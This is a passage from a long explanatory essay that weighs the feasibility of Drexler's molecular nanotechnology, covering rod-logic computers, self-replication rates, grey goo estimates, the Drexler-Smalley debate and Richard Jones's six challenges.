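Drexler also designed a mechanical computer whose basic parts are rods that slide in channels and cross at right angles. The rods have small knobs along their sides, and when one rod slides forward, its knob may block another. A rod that moves can represent a 1 and a blocked rod a 0, so crossing rods can carry out the logical operations that transistors perform in a chip.

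His example has a million of these crossings and would fit into a cube 400 nanometres across, smaller than most bacteria. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, it would use about 60 billionths of a watt. It would carry out about a billion instructions per second, which gives the first table's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second per watt.

Heat would limit such computers more than size would. A cubic centimetre packed solid with them would give off about a million watts, ten times what Drexler thought coolant could remove, so only about a tenth of them could run at full speed. Those would still execute 10<sup>21</sup> instructions per second in total.

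Drexler chose sliding rods because, in 1992, they were easier to analyse than electronics on the same scale, not because he thought they were the best possible way to compute. Four years later, he and Merkle analysed a different design and estimated that it would release 10,000 times less heat per operation, though *If Anyone Builds It* describes this estimate as less carefully conservative.

Recent critics doubt that the rods themselves would work as well as Drexler calculated. They start from the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a well-established link between friction and thermal noise. Whatever drains energy from a moving rod, such as vibrations in the surrounding diamond, also gives the rod random kicks, so more friction means more noise. Drexler's figure for energy loss is about as low as a flawless block of diamond could achieve at that speed. Separate rods that slide and knock against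 each other should lose more, by a factor of a hundred to a thousand according to the critics.

One critic first suggested that thermal noise would move a rod by about 0.7 nanometres each cycle, enough to turn a 1 into a 0. A defender replied that this overlooked the knobs. A rod pressed against a stop is hard to dislodge, because moving it further means pushing atoms into each other, and noise strong enough to do that would also break ordinary chemical bonds. The critic conceded that the rods would stay in place if the mechanism worked as Drexler described, but still thought his figures for friction and noise were unrealistically low because they came close to quantum mechanical limits.

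Both sides agreed that making the rods large and slow enough would solve the problem, but the rods might then be no better than transistors. If every energy loss were a thousand times greater, performance would fall from 10<sup>16</sup> to about 10<sup>13</sup> instructions per second per watt. The criticism therefore removes much of the reason for wanting a mechanical computer, though it does not show that one is impossible. It weakens the case for a nanofactory less, because a nanofactory could use electronic controls.

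Experiments on friction also give mixed support to Drexler's calculations. In 2000 John Cumings and Alex Zettl reported in *Science* that they had made a bearing from nested carbon nanotubes, one sliding inside another with very little friction. The Foresight Institute's *Low friction nanoscale linear bearings* (2000) notes that a commentary in the same journal credited Drexler with foreseeing the technique. But critics point out that even the best nanotube bearings seem to have orders of magnitude more friction than his calculations predict.

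Simulations can't yet replace experiments here. When critics reviewed the subject in the early 2020s, the most accurate quantum simulations were hard to run for more than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). One cycle of Drexler's computer would take about a thousand picoseconds. Faster methods can simulate longer periods, but they rely on approximations that may be wrong for surfaces nobody has made.

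### How fast could a factory copy itself?

Suppose a self-copying system has a mass of a trillionth of a gram, about the same as a bacterium. Growing it to a kilogram means multiplying its mass by 10<sup>15</sup>, which takes about 50 doublings. This would take just over two days at one hour per doubling, or almost six days at Drexler's more cautious figure of 10,000 seconds.

The size of the first machine therefore matters much less than whether the system can make all of its own parts. Starting with a one-gram machine would save 40 doublings, or less than two days. But if even one essential component has to come from an ordinary factory, the whole system can grow only as fast as that factory delivers it.

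Raw materials are another limit. *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online*, which is sympathetic to Drexler, says the machines would probably need ultrapure gases, various trace metals and electricity, so they would depend on the chemical industry and the power grid. Drexler thinks nanofactories could also use materials found almost anywhere, once a separate processor had extracted the right elements, and could take carbon from the air. But air contains so little carbon that making one kilogram of diamond would require processing about 5,000 cubic metres of it, the volume of two Olympic swimming pools.

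Energy is a more serious limit. Extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules, and Drexler suggested that a nanofactory might use five or ten times the theoretical minimum. At five times the minimum, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself in an hour would need about 46 kilowatts, as much as a few dozen homes use. After 20 doublings, about 1,000 tonnes of factories would need 46 gigawatts, about 50% more than all AI data centres were using in late 2025.

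If the factories kept doubling every hour, their waste heat would pass Freitas's limit for the planet after about 35 hours. Long before then, their owners would have had to build an enormous power supply. Hourly doubling is therefore plausible for the first few kilograms, if the machines work at all, but not for a whole economy.

Freitas also studied what would happen if self-copying machines escaped human control and fed on the environment, a scenario often called "grey goo". In a 2000 study, he considered machines about a micron wide that floated in the air, ran on sunlight and built copies of themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen around them. According to If Anyone Builds It, he calculated that they could black out the sky in less than three days while consuming the entire biosphere.

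Such machines could spread faster than this, though Freitas took it to be the limit. According to a footnote on the same website, he gave his machines heavy shielding because Drexler had assumed in *Nanosystems* that a single hit from radiation would disable a machine. The shielding made up most of their mass and slowed their copying. The assumption was false, so real machines might need less shielding and copy themselves faster.

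The mistake illustrates how exploratory engineering can mislead. Drexler wanted a lower bound on what machines could do, so he could safely exaggerate the danger from radiation. Freitas wanted an upper bound, which the same exaggeration could make too low. Since some of Freitas's other assumptions were cautious in the opposite direction, his result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The footnote suggests that the true minimum could be three hours or thirty days, but almost certainly not three years. The website gives no calculation for this range, which applies only if someone can build such a machine.

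### From a drawing to a machine

Freitas's artificial red blood cell illustrates what a design on paper can establish. In 1998 he described a sphere one micron across, with a wall of diamond or sapphire-like crystal, that would carry oxygen under pressure. He calculated that the wall could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but set the pressure at only 1,000 to leave a wide safety margin. Per unit of volume, the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the body's tissues as a natural red blood cell. A person with enough of these cells could hold their breath for about four hours.

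The tank's strength follows convincingly from the strength of the crystal, and natural red blood cells clearly store far less oxygen than physics allows. But the design also needs pumps that can sort molecules, sensors, a power source that runs on blood sugar and a computer made of Drexler's rods. Freitas expected the body to tolerate the cells because doctors already use diamond-like coatings on some implants. Those coatings are reasonable evidence that the body would tolerate the material, but weaker evidence that it would tolerate trillions of small spheres moving through the blood. *If Anyone Builds It* itself says that Freitas's exact design might well fail.

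The calculations also don't explain how to make the sphere, a perfect one-kilogram ball of diamond that is easy to describe but very hard to produce. Drexler acknowledged this gap in 2015. He told Open Philanthropy that soft materials such as proteins and DNA are difficult to design with, but chemists already know how to make the molecules, while hard materials are simple to design with, but nobody can yet make the machines. *Nanosystems* mostly covers hard machines, which are the easiest to analyse but the furthest from being built.

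Drexler proposed a route to the factory in the last two of the book's sixteen chapters. He worked backwards from the finished factory, asking at each step what simpler machine could build the current one. The resulting route, like the plan in his 1981 paper, starts with soft molecules in water and ends with hard, dry machines. The outline is sensible, but much less detailed than his description of the factory. If nobody can carry out one of the steps, this route will fail, though another might still work.

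Some of Drexler's critics accept his physics but doubt the route to building the machines. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, wrote in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his blog Soft Machines, that he found no broken physical laws and no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*. He still expected serious difficulties, and told Open Philanthropy that he doubted whether anyone could develop hard machines from soft ones. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list by supporters of the technology, begins by saying that researchers must overcome a great many problems just to demonstrate that it is feasible.

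The most official assessment came in 2006 from the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Its report, a review of the federal nanotechnology programme requested by Congress, devoted four pages to whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Open Philanthropy found that the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but refused to rely on them. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

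The committee had trouble judging the work because it was neither ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. The committee recommended funding experiments to connect the abstract models to laboratory results.

The committee named no flaws, but this is only weak support for Drexler, since four pages leave little room to check a long technical book. The committee's caution about efficiency is better supported, because nearly two decades later, people applying the same physics to the same sliding rods still disagreed about the energy losses by a factor of a hundred or more.

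## Does chemistry rule out molecular assemblers?

Drexler's figure of one error in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts applies only to suitable reactions, and many chemists doubted that enough of these exist. The best-known doubter was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley argued in 2001 that self-copying molecular robots were impossible, and he and Drexler debated this in print in 2003, though much of the argument was by then more than a decade old.

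### An early exchange

In *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), the science journalist Simson Garfinkel complained that Drexler treated atoms like the balls in a model kit. A robot arm could easily pick up a lone atom, because lone atoms stick to almost anything, but releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. Small groups of atoms are easier to handle, but a protein that carries them usually fits only one or two kinds. With the wrong tool, the group either slips out or never comes off.

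Drexler replied that assemblers would generally not handle individual atoms. A conveyor would bring their arms tools already loaded with reactive molecules. Every tool would have the same handle but a specialised tip. A limited set of tools could make many products, because a long series of simple steps can build something complicated. Garfinkel thought this only restated the question of how a few tools could do so much. Drexler answered that organic chemists and living cells already do this. His reply is fair but limited, because neither chemists nor cells can build a block of diamond to an atomic plan.

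They also disagreed about a ring of four carbon atoms in Drexler's mechanical computer. The ring was similar to cyclobutadiene, a notoriously unstable molecule, and Garfinkel asked how it could survive in a computer if cyclobutadiene started to disintegrate at 25 kelvin. Drexler answered that cyclobutadiene molecules react with each other at that temperature rather than fall apart, and that they couldn't react if a machine held them in place. The ring survives even at room temperature when bulky side groups keep other molecules away. Drexler had the stronger argument, and the exchange shows that a molecule's behaviour in a flask can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a machine.

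### Fat fingers

Smalley wrote that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he answered the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive with "never". He also worried that fear of such robots would turn the public against nanotechnology, which may help explain why he called them impossible and not just difficult.

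An atom's bonds depend on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so an arm that inserts a new atom disturbs its neighbours. Smalley reasoned that the robot would need another arm to control each neighbour. But the whole reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, and the arms' fingers, which are also made of atoms, would not all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. Hal Finney (2001), who posted extracts from the article to a mailing list, found little in it that was new. In a 1997 interview with David Pescovitz, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Smalley had already said that 10 to 20 atoms are critically involved in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so the robot would have up to 60 movements to control.

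Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three other letters as *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003). He wrote that his assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'", because they would guide whole reactive molecules. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so the stickiness that Smalley complained about holds them in place without extra fingers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that many reactions involve only two reactants, and if one is already part of the workpiece, a single finger can bring the other.

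Drexler also said this had always been his proposal. That is true of his technical papers, but he had conceded to Garfinkel in 1990 that he sometimes used language suggesting construction atom by atom, so Smalley's misreading was partly Drexler's fault.

Richard Jones, who doubts that Drexler's programme will succeed, found a deeper flaw in Smalley's argument. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* on Soft Machines (MNT is molecular nanotechnology), he points out that the argument would rule out ordinary chemistry too. Nobody controls 60 movements in a flask, yet chemists often get the product they want. Jones explains this by picturing the energy of every possible arrangement of the atoms as a landscape, with the starting molecules in one valley, the product in another and a mountain pass between them. The atoms could in principle take countless other routes, but they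 hardly ever do, because nearly all of those routes cross higher ground.

The effect is very strong. If the pass on a wrong route is higher than the pass on the right one by an energy *E*, then at temperature *T* the atoms favour the right route by a factor of roughly

e<sup>*E*/*kT*</sup>

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Chemists often measure such energies in electronvolts, and breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 of them. At room temperature, a difference of 0.5 electronvolts makes the right route about 250 million times more likely. Drexler's one error in 10<sup>15</sup> would need a difference of about 0.9 electronvolts, a quarter of the strength of that bond. Some reactions have so large a margin and others don't, which is why the designer has to choose them carefully.

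Jones also cites an experiment in which researchers used an STM to bring two molecules of iodobenzene together and join them into biphenyl. They worked at 20 kelvin and used electrons from the STM's tip to make the molecules react, so pushing alone was not enough. But Jones suspects Smalley's argument would have ruled out the experiment.

Crowding remains a problem for some reactions. *Nanosystems* describes one in which a tool bonds to a carbon atom, loosening the hydrogen attached to it, while a second tool comes in at right angles and pulls the hydrogen off. The tools have to reach points only a few tenths of a nanometre apart. In a discussion under Jones's *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who manipulates single molecules with microscope tips, objected that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would get in each other's way.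 Finney replied that Drexler was describing a mature technology, which might have much sharper tips. Moriarty answered that surface physics limits the shape of any tip, however advanced the technology. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing reactions that need only one tool, but that leaves fewer reactions.

### Sticky fingers

Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is a version of Garfinkel's objection about getting an atom off the arm. The tool's atoms would bond to whatever they were carrying, so the tool often could not release it in the right place.

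As in the earlier example of building diamond, the arm stretches the fragment's bonds to the tool and to the surface when it draws back, and normally the weaker bond breaks. The fragment stays on the surface if its bond to the tool breaks first.

A tool that removes atoms must instead bind them more strongly than the surface does. Pulling a hydrogen atom off a carbon atom like those on a diamond surface takes about 4.2 electronvolts, compared with about 5.8 for an ethynyl group, a pair of carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. An ethynyl tip can therefore take hydrogen from diamond and keep it, and supporters of mechanosynthesis have proposed using it for this purpose. But it could not put the hydrogen back. The factory would need another tool that binds hydrogen more weakly to do that, and some way of removing the hydrogen from the ethynyl tip before its next use.

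A tool that moves a molecular fragment from a supply to a product must bind the fragment more tightly than the supply does but less tightly than the product does. Sites on a product differ in how tightly they bind the fragment, so a tool that releases it at one site may fail to release it at another.

Drexler's solution was a tool that holds an atom firmly while carrying it, then weakens its grip to release it. One of his drawings, printed with the 2003 letters, shows the tool carrying a carbon atom on a double bond, which consists of a strong sigma bond and a weaker pi bond. The tool pushes the carbon into a strained part of the workpiece, where it bonds easily. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks the pi bond, and pulls away, which breaks the sigma bond.

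A reaction that can be drawn may not work reliably. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle spent years simulating another tool, designed to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. Moriarty cited a success rate of only 20 percent in simulation and thought this was a bad sign for an experiment. Drexler's factory would need a far higher success rate.

Still, the sticky fingers problem does not prove that molecular assemblers are impossible. Smalley wrote only that release would "often" be impossible, and a factory needs only the reactions in which release is possible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the same point and gives the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells, as an example of a device that avoids both of Smalley's problems.

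### Does precise chemistry need water?

Drexler's open letter had also said that enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without fingers. Smalley agreed that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water and so cannot build anything that water would destroy. Life produces wood, flesh and bone, but no steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. Assemblers that relied on enzymes would have the same limits, and any that worked without water would need what Smalley called "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

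Smalley's claim that enzymes need water was wrong, at least as he put it. A reader of Soft Machines pointed to work by Alexander Klibanov, who found that some enzymes work better without water. This doesn't help Drexler's case much, because cells still have to make those enzymes in water, and no known enzyme builds diamond.

Drexler himself answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. In what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, so they wouldn't need a liquid to drift in. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site would reproduce some of the effects of a solvent. The arm would hold the two molecules in the best alignment while their natural vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second.

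If one collision in a million led to a reaction, the molecules would react after about a microsecond on average, which is roughly the speed Drexler's factory needs. But the timing of each reaction is random, so that average isn't fast enough, a problem Ian Ollmann raised in a comment on Soft Machines. Moving on too early leaves a gap in the product, while waiting too long risks an unwanted reaction. To keep the chance of moving on too early down to one in 10<sup>15</sup>, the machine would have to wait about 35 times the average reaction time. To do this a million times a second, it would need a reaction that succeeds about once in 30,000 collisions. That requirement excludes slow reactions, but it doesn't depend on water.

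Industry already makes metals, silicon and diamond without enzymes or water. In chemical vapour deposition, for example, engineers grow a solid such as diamond from a hot gas. They don't control where each atom lands, whereas an enzyme controls its reaction closely. Drexler's assemblers would need both the range of materials that industrial chemistry can make and the control of an enzyme. Smalley's argument shows that no familiar process offers both, but it doesn't rule out a new process that would.

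By the end of the exchange, the two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the arm would need "something very much like an enzyme" at its tip. In 1997 he had said that with a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it". So he did not object to a robot arm as such, but he doubted that a stiff, dry tip could be as selective as an enzyme.

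Drexler did little to remove that doubt. Smalley had reasonably asked him for specific reactions, but his reply mostly described computers, conveyors and factory design and referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the rest. Smalley then drew the unreasonable conclusion that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work.

### How many reactions would work?

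Smalley's best objection, made in his last letter, doesn't depend on his arguments about fingers or water. He wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that work reliably by mechanosynthesis would be anything but "a very, very short list".

Moriarty's view is similar, although he rejects most of Smalley's reasoning. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that he told an interviewer Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and that Smalley's objections to the physical chemistry were flawed. Moriarty called Drexler's choice of materials in *Nanosystems* careful and clever, but he does not believe anyone could extend the method to arbitrary materials or scale it up to make large objects from them. His opinion carries particular weight because he won funding to attempt mechanosynthesis himself.

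Hydrogen-covered diamond is a good choice because its surface atoms stay where they are. On most bare surfaces, atoms with unused bonds shift into new patterns that pair those bonds up, and a machine cannot build to plan on a surface that rearranges itself. Chris Phoenix, who designed the nanofactory in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, suggested choosing another surface in such cases. Moriarty replied that very few surfaces stay put. Jones complained more generally that Drexler's supporters tend to say "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". He wrote that every system they have to discard takes them further from a machine that can build anything chemistry allows.

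When a reaction fails, engineers normally try another, but this helps only if the substitute is likely to work where the first failed. Suppose a factory needs 20 kinds of reaction, each with a 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all 20 work is only 12 percent. With two equally promising substitutes for each reaction, the chance of having a working option for all 20 rises to 98 percent. But this assumes that the substitutes fail for unrelated reasons, and a surface that rearranges itself might spoil a reaction and both its substitutes.

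One successful reaction would not show that a general assembler is possible. According to Soft Machines, even a basic building step has several parts, from uncovering a site on the surface to covering it again. Each material needs its own procedure, and even within diamond, Moriarty notes, adding one carbon atom takes a very different tool from adding a pair. He warned that completing a single cycle would not "open the flood gates" to molecular manufacturing. The same caution applies to the recent STM experiments that Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* connects with the debate.

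Biostasis also notes that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions and specialised tools. Ray Kurzweil, who sides with him in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, accepts that any particular assembler could build only from the parts supplied to it. A nanofactory could be extremely useful even if it made only diamond. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* reports that in the late 1990s Merkle described a set of reactions for building diamondoid products, including reactions that would prepare the tools for reuse. This is the kind of answer Smalley had asked for, and it suggests that a short list of reactions could be enough. But Phoenix only assumes in his factory design that some chemistry of this kind would work in practice, and a factory that copies itself must make its own tool tips as well as the diamond.

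## Do living cells show that it can be done?

Bacteria, algae and human cells all build the molecular machines they run on and use them to build another cell. Physics therefore permits self-copying molecular machinery, and supporters of molecular nanotechnology regard this as some of their best evidence. Richard Jones agrees that it is Drexler's most compelling argument, but he argues in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) that cells are evidence for a very different kind of machine from the one Drexler wants.

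### What cells prove

The ribosome is the closest thing in nature to an assembler. It reads a strand of messenger RNA three letters at a time and joins amino acids in the order the letters specify, so a new strand makes it produce a new protein. Another machine, ATP synthase, uses a rotor turned by a flow of protons to make the cell's main fuel molecule. Algae contain both machines, and If Anyone Builds It describes algae as solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day.

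Nature's molecular machines also produce billions of tons a year, as Drexler notes in a letter that Jones reprinted in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*.

Jones accepts all of this. At a 2005 debate at the University of Nottingham, published as *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?*, he said that sophisticated nanoscale machines must be possible "because biology is full of them". His doubts are about what else follows from the existence of these biological machines.

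A ribosome is programmable only within narrow limits. It makes chains from about 20 kinds of amino acid, which all have the same backbone and join by the same reaction, so one machine can handle them all. A factory for arbitrary solids would have no shared backbone or reaction to rely on. Jones raised a similar doubt in an exchange quoted in Foresight Institute's *Debate with Soft Machines continues*, writing that general-purpose manufacturing would need some common way of representing all material things.

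Yudkowsky and Soares answer that proteins can make other materials. Some enzymes help to build bone, and others make the ingredients of lignin, the tough polymer in wood. They think genes could almost certainly also produce a tiny arm that handles single atoms, though evolution would be unlikely to produce one because a partly formed arm would be useless. Bone and wood show that soft machinery can make harder materials, but cells don't place the atoms of a bone one at a time. The mineral crystals grow within a scaffold of protein fibres, and their exact arrangement varies. Cells therefore prove that programmable assembly, self-copying and the production of hard materials are each possible, but not that one machine could build a hard object to an atomic plan.

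### How good a designer is evolution?

Supporters also argue that engineers should be able to do much better than cells, because evolution produces poor designs. *If Anyone Builds It* gives three reasons.

Evolution is slow. A mutation that gives its carriers 3 percent more offspring has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and when it does spread, it takes an average of 768 generations. Evolution also can't start from scratch, since every new design begins as a small error in an old one. The nerve that controls a giraffe's throat runs from the brain down the whole neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, about 15 feet in all. The same route was direct in fish. Changes that help only in combination are also hard to evolve. If five gene variants are useless separately and each occurs in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 will have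 all five.

Freely rotating wheels may be an example, because a wheel is useless without a bearing. Yudkowsky and Soares know of only three that evolved, in ATP synthase, the whip-like tails of bacteria, and the whip-like tails of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

At the Nottingham debate, John Storrs Hall, then chief scientist at the nanotechnology software company Nanorex, concluded instead from these wheels that the laws of physics favour mechanical engineering at the molecular scale. He pointed out that bacteria have both wheels and propellers, while cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a simpler explanation in a footnote. An animal's wheel would twist the blood vessels that fed it, but a molecular wheel needs no blood supply.

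Jones, who has a much higher opinion of evolution, argues in Physics World that billions of years have made life highly optimised for the physics of its own scale, and that engineers will find it very hard to produce better organisms. Both views can be right, because natural selection refines designs well but is bad at reaching very different ones. By Jones's figure, ATP synthase converts energy with more than 95 percent efficiency, so an engineer could hardly improve on that. Engineers have the best chance of outdoing evolution with designs that no series of small, useful steps would reach.

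Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite comparison is between birds and aircraft, which can carry ten thousand times as much as birds and fly ten times as fast. But no aircraft can build another aircraft. The comparison is a good reason to expect engineered products to outperform biological ones, and a weaker reason to expect them to copy themselves better.

### Are weak bonds a defect?

Protein is also a weak material. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the forces that fold a protein to static cling and say they are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes more than a hundred times the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature. Breaking a typical hydrogen bond, one of the forces that hold a protein's shape, takes only a few times that thermal energy. Heat therefore keeps breaking individual hydrogen bonds but almost never breaks a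 bond between carbon atoms.

They think evolution uses weak bonds because weak bonds make molecules easier to improve. A random change to a loosely folded molecule often produces a slightly different molecule that still works, while a change to a rigid one is less likely to produce anything useful. An engineer who can plan several changes at once doesn't need molecules that tolerate random changes.

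One physicist objected online that Yudkowsky had often overstated the point by contrasting proteins with "covalently bonded" machines. Covalent bonds run the whole length of a protein's chain, and some proteins have extra ones between different parts of the chain. In a reply that appears in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky says that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, so a frame of steel beams joined with sticky tape is as weak as the tape. This explains well why flesh tears. But he concedes that it doesn't explain why bone is weaker than diamond, since he considers the individual bonds in bone mineral about as strong as diamond's. He attributes most of that difference to bone's irregular structure.

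Strength and toughness are also different properties. Diamond withstands enormous steady pressure, but a sharp blow can shatter it. One contributor to the same discussion puts the toughness of bone at about 2 to 4 on a standard scale and that of ordinary diamond at about 2, although a specially structured diamond has reached 26.6. Another, a physicist, estimates that the best possible carbon composite would beat bone, tooth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. That would still be a great improvement, but much smaller than a comparison of single bonds suggests.

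Weak bonds are also useful. An enzyme can hold a molecule with weak bonds, bend around it, help it react and then let go, which avoids much of Smalley's sticky fingers problem. Proteins that unfold when heated can often fold again. Cells can also break worn-out proteins into amino acids and reuse them, while a broken diamond gear would be much harder to recycle.

None of this makes softness essential. Some small, fully covalent catalysts speed up some of the same reactions as enzymes without changing shape much, though they are generally less active. But an engineer who gives up weak bonds must find other ways to release molecules, repair damage and recycle parts.

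### The physics of a warm, wet cell

Jones thinks cells are soft mainly because softness suits the conditions they work in. His example is the nanosubmarine, which magazine illustrators like to show sailing through the bloodstream like a full-sized vessel. Suppose such a submarine were a ball 100 nanometres across.

Its first problem would be viscosity. Engineers compare inertia with viscosity by calculating the Reynolds number, which is an object's size times its speed times the density of the fluid, divided by the fluid's viscosity. The number is about a billion for a real submarine and about one ten-thousandth for the tiny one moving at a millimetre per second. If the engine stopped, the tiny submarine would coast for less than a hundredth of the width of an atom.

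Random collisions with water molecules, called Brownian motion, would also knock the submarine about. They would typically move it about 3 microns along any given line in a second, or 30 times its own width. They would turn it to face a new direction about every thousandth of a second, so steering would be hopeless.

Jones summarises the difference with an equation. Newton's law says that the force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration, *F* = *ma*. In water, the object also feels drag and random kicks:

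*ma* = *F* − *γv* + *R*

Here *v* is the submarine's speed, *γ* measures the drag and *R* is the constantly changing force of the collisions. For something this small, *ma* is negligible, so the speed is (*F* + *R*)/*γ*. The submarine therefore moves only while a force acts on it, and much of that force is random.

The submarine's third problem would be strong surface forces. Two flat, dry faces 10 nanometres square typically attract each other with more than a thousand times the energy of thermal motion, so thermal motion won't separate them. Water weakens the attraction, but blood is full of proteins that stick to almost anything. Jones expects the submarine would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

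Cells benefit from these conditions. Many of their structures assemble themselves from parts with matching sticky patches. Brownian motion shakes the parts through different combinations until the right patches meet, and surface forces then hold them together. Muscles also depend on flexible molecules, and Jones says that collisions with water make those molecules change shape.

Jones concludes that designers should copy cells and work "with the grain" of nanoscale physics, using soft materials that assemble themselves. He thinks Drexler's stiff machinery works against that physics and is the approach least likely to succeed. Drexler replied in his letter that *Nanosystems* had analysed both surface forces and thermal motion, and that advanced molecular machines could differ from cells as much as a jet differs from a bird. Jones agreed that Drexler understood the physics, but objected that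 he tried to engineer around it instead of exploiting it as cells do.

### Wet nanobots and dry factories

Two of the main reasons for copying cells would not apply to Drexler's machines, because they would mostly work in a sealed vacuum. There would be no water to slow them down or knock them about, and inertia would matter again. Heat would still make their parts vibrate, as the robot arm calculation showed, and dry surfaces stick together even more strongly than wet ones.

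Drexler made a similar point when he complained to Jones that life had never had a chance to evolve machines that work without water. On Soft Machines, Jones conceded that a design can be optimal only for a particular environment. He did not rule out that Drexler's machines might work in an ultra-high vacuum at 3 kelvin, but he found machines for ordinary conditions more interesting, especially for medicine. A reader pointed out that Drexler's calculations were for room temperature. The success of soft machines in water is little evidence of whether stiff ones would work in a vacuum at room temperature. Judging that requires evidence about friction, vibration and chemical stability.

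Jones's argument is much stronger against nanobots in the bloodstream, which can't avoid water. In *The slow road to digital matter*, he applies it to the nanobots Kurzweil expects to read the state of a human brain. Freitas's artificial red blood cell would have a dry interior and a wet surface, and Jones expects proteins to clog the valves between them. The reader on Soft Machines suggested a soft outer coating, since the device needs to exchange only small molecules such as oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose. That might work, but the part touching the blood would then follow Jones's principles.

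The closest thing to a medical nanobot that doctors have used widely is also soft. Jones gives the example of the particles that carry messenger RNA into cells in some covid vaccines. These particles rely on self-assembly and contain no gears or bearings.

### Jones's six challenges

In December 2005 Jones turned his criticisms into a research programme, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Most of the challenges apply to a dry factory as well as to a medical nanobot.

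| Challenge | Jones's worry | Research he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable parts | Small pieces of diamond may rearrange their surfaces into something like graphite | Quantum calculations for particular machine parts |
| Thermal noise | Moving parts and their mountings all wobble | Simulations of whole machines, including the mountings |
| Friction | Drexler's estimates look much too low where simulations allow a comparison | Simulations of simple machines under power, informed by newer work on friction |
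| A motor | *Nanosystems* gives only the outline of an electrostatic motor | A design that specifies every atom, followed by tests |
| A sealed interior | Raw materials must get in while water and oxygen stay out | A rigid pump or valve that admits only the chosen molecule |
| A route | Nobody has a concrete plan for getting from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones | Such a plan, and work with microscopists on direct mechanosynthesis |

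Some of these problems would make others worse. Friction produces heat, and heat makes unstable parts more likely to rearrange. Drexler's motor relies on electrons jumping across a narrow gap, and the current typically falls about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres the gap widens. A part that wobbled by 0.06 nanometres could therefore change the current about fourfold.

It is hard to bring raw material into the sealed interior without letting in stray molecules. Drexler proposes a sorting rotor, a wheel with pockets that fit only the desired molecule. It picks the molecules up outside and releases them inside. Cells have similar pumps, but Jones points out that those are flexible and can tolerate mistakes. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> carbon atoms. If one stray molecule got in for every billion of those atoms, the total would be 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, or three or four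 for every arm in the one-kilogram-an-hour design described earlier.

Jones asked for a filter that worked with 100 percent efficiency, but acknowledged in the comments that thermodynamics rules out perfect separation by a membrane. But a factory doesn't need a perfect filter. Two filters in a row, each letting through one in every billion strays, would cut the total to about 50 million if they worked independently. Most of the arms would never encounter one. The harder problem is building a rigid filter that good and keeping it from clogging.

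Jones said that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it, recommend $2 million for preliminary studies instead, and ask the applicants to come back in two years. Supporters soon pointed to a 2006 simulation in which a tool reliably placed pairs of carbon atoms on diamond at room temperature. Jones welcomed the simulation but replied that it tested one building step and did not show that the finished gears and rotors would be stable.

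The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, later included Jones's concerns in its list of technical challenges. In 2025 Jones wrote in *The slow road to digital matter* that he did not think researchers had made much progress on them. None of his six concerns shows that the technology is impossible, but working cells don't help resolve most of them, because cells have no diamond gears, dry bearings or vacuum seals.

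### Could dry machines outcompete bacteria?

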